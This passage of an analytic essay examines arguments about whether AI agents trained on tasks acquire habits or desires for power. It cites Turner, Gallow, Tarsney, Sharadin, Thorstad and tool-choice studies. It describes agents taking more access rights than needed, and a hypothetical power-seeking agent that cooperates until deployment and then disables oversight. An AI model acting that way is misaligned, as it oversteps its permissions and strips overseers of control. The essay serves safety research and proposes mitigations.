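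Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems which rely on heuristics may be less prone to extreme power-seeking, though nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They suggest research on building AI that follows heuristics and doesn't plan, because such AI might reduce the risk of a takeover without being easier to misuse. It would be less useful, however, since many of the tasks developers want AI to do require planning.

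### Power for its own sake

Turner has since argued that a reinforced tendency could itself become a desire for power. In a 2024 post under the name turntrout, he set out the argument roughly like this:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will strengthen and generalize behavior that completes tasks reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
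4. The AI will seek power in order to complete them.
5. Training will repeatedly reinforce the actions that gained power.
6. There is a fair chance that the strengthened parts of the network will then favor power for the AI itself, as well as for the user's benefit.

He concludes that there is a fair chance the AI will seek power for itself when it can. The first five steps describe the company's agent well, if we count access rights as a kind of power. The last step is the most doubtful. In training, the agent nearly always used its rights to do the user's job, so an agent that values access would have earned about the same reward as one that values finished jobs. A desire for power is therefore possible, but this does not make it likely. Developers could make it less likely by adding training jobs in which unnecessary rights lower the score.

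In a comment on Turner's post, the writer gwern saw no difference between these intrinsic drives and ordinary instrumental ones. An agent might keep some savings or buy a little spare computing power without being able to say what it would use them for. To gwern, this is prudent, like buying insurance. Every agent also has to stop deliberating at some level and act. A muscle contracts in response to a nerve signal, with no deliberation about the movement's purpose, but the movement still has one.

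This is a good reason not to infer a desire for power from a few unnecessary purchases, but the two kinds of drive would respond differently to some changes. Suppose the company guarantees that its agent will receive any rights it needs within a second, and charges it a small fee for holding rights between jobs. An agent that kept rights as insurance should give them up. An agent that values them for their own sake may keep paying, and so may one that holds them out of habit, at least until the fees retrain it.

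Differences like this may not show up in training. An agent with a kludge of motivations, an agent that wants reward and an agent that wants long-term power could all request the same rights. After training, the agent with the kludge is unlikely to carry out a competent strategy unlike anything it has practiced. The reward-seeking agent may find unusual ways to get reward as it becomes more capable. The power-seeking agent has a reason to cooperate until developers deploy it, and then to disable oversight or influence how they train later models. Even a correct diagnosis of an agent's motives might not stay correct, because agents with better memory or more contact with one another could develop new motives after deployment.

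### What the skeptics' results still cover

Several philosophers have argued that the goal-based case for expecting power-seeking is weaker than it looks. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a rational superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He finds that she will tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or lead to more choices later, but he finds no similar tendency to seek resources or protect herself. Preferring more choices does not always make her safer. If she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette that gives her another turn if she survives, she is more likely to play, other things being equal.

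Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, and sets aside the idea that training her for a task would give her a desire to do it. A reinforced tendency is not random in this way, because particular rewards strengthened it. His results therefore have little bearing on an agent that earned reward by collecting access rights, though they do give us less reason to expect power-seeking in an agent we know nothing about.

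*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic to the convergence argument. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and asks what we could predict about its preferences if we knew nothing else about its goals. He finds that power is useful for most goals in several precise senses, but that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more of it. An agent that likes most outcomes will mainly want the power to prevent a few bad ones, while one that dislikes most outcomes will want the power to bring about a few good ones. The argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which almost any such agent would find attractive.

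That prediction doesn't apply to habits. An agent that habitually requests administrator rights would not try to take over the world just because it had the chance, unless the opportunity contained the cue for its habit. But Tarsney also notes that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an intrinsic attraction to power is as likely as an intrinsic aversion to it. Training can make one more likely than the other. Attraction becomes more likely if the agent earned reward thousands of times after gaining access, and aversion does if developers regularly penalized needless access.

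The instrumental convergence argument supports its alarming conclusion only if extreme resources serve almost any goal better than moderate ones. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks this is false. For example, a person who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an agent able to do many things at once could pursue its goal directly and also seek power, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in less important ways.

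Sharadin objects to the claim that harmless goals would lead to dangerous behavior, so his argument does not cover an agent that values power for its own sake. His point about amounts still matters for habits. If three extra permissions were often useful in training and three hundred never were, the agent may stop at a few. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply does not apply here, because it assumes an agent that chooses means to a goal.

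Thorstad makes the most widely applicable objection, which is that pursuing power is different from pursuing it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. The objection applies to a reinforced tendency as much as to a goal. The studies of tool choice show that agents take more access than they need, but that is much less extreme than trying to take control of humanity. Anyone who argues that the tendency would lead to catastrophe still has to explain why it would grow and why nothing else the system had learned would restrain it.

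### Dangers peculiar to habits

Some risks are greater with habits than with goals, including the risk that a behavior outlasts its purpose. Thorstad doubts that capable language models would hoard keys as the game-playing agent did. When he put the idea to GPT-4o, its answer was that hoarding keys would be counterproductive. But a model that can explain why an action is pointless may still take it, and GPT-OSS-20B picked up useless keys in many of its runs.

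Unneeded rights may also go unnoticed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one company's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed. An agent's surplus rights would look ordinary in such places. Companies could reduce this risk by making rights expire after each job, which would limit the habit's effects even if the agent never learned to give rights up. If the habit led the agent to request them again, the requests would at least appear in the logs.

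Another danger comes from running many copies of the same model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 2% chance each day of requesting master credentials it doesn't need. If the copies act independently, the company will see about 20 requests a day. If instead every copy makes the request during an outage that happens on 2% of days, there will be none on most days and 1,000 at once on the others. The average is the same, but the second pattern could overwhelm the people who review requests. It might also look like a conspiracy, even though the copies were only responding to the same cue.

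Using models from several developers might not solve this. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from six developers on jobs involving email, online shopping and files. Each model had to choose from a list of skills (written instructions for a kind of task), some of which gave it more authority than others. The models failed in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases, mostly by choosing a skill with more authority than necessary. In a later test of tool choice, failures reached 92% when a broader tool looked faster or simpler.

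The broader options often required less detailed input, which may explain part of the similarity between models. Similar failure rates also don't show that the models failed on the same requests. Before relying on a mix of models to prevent simultaneous failures, a company would need to give them all the same requests under the same outage and count how often they fail together.
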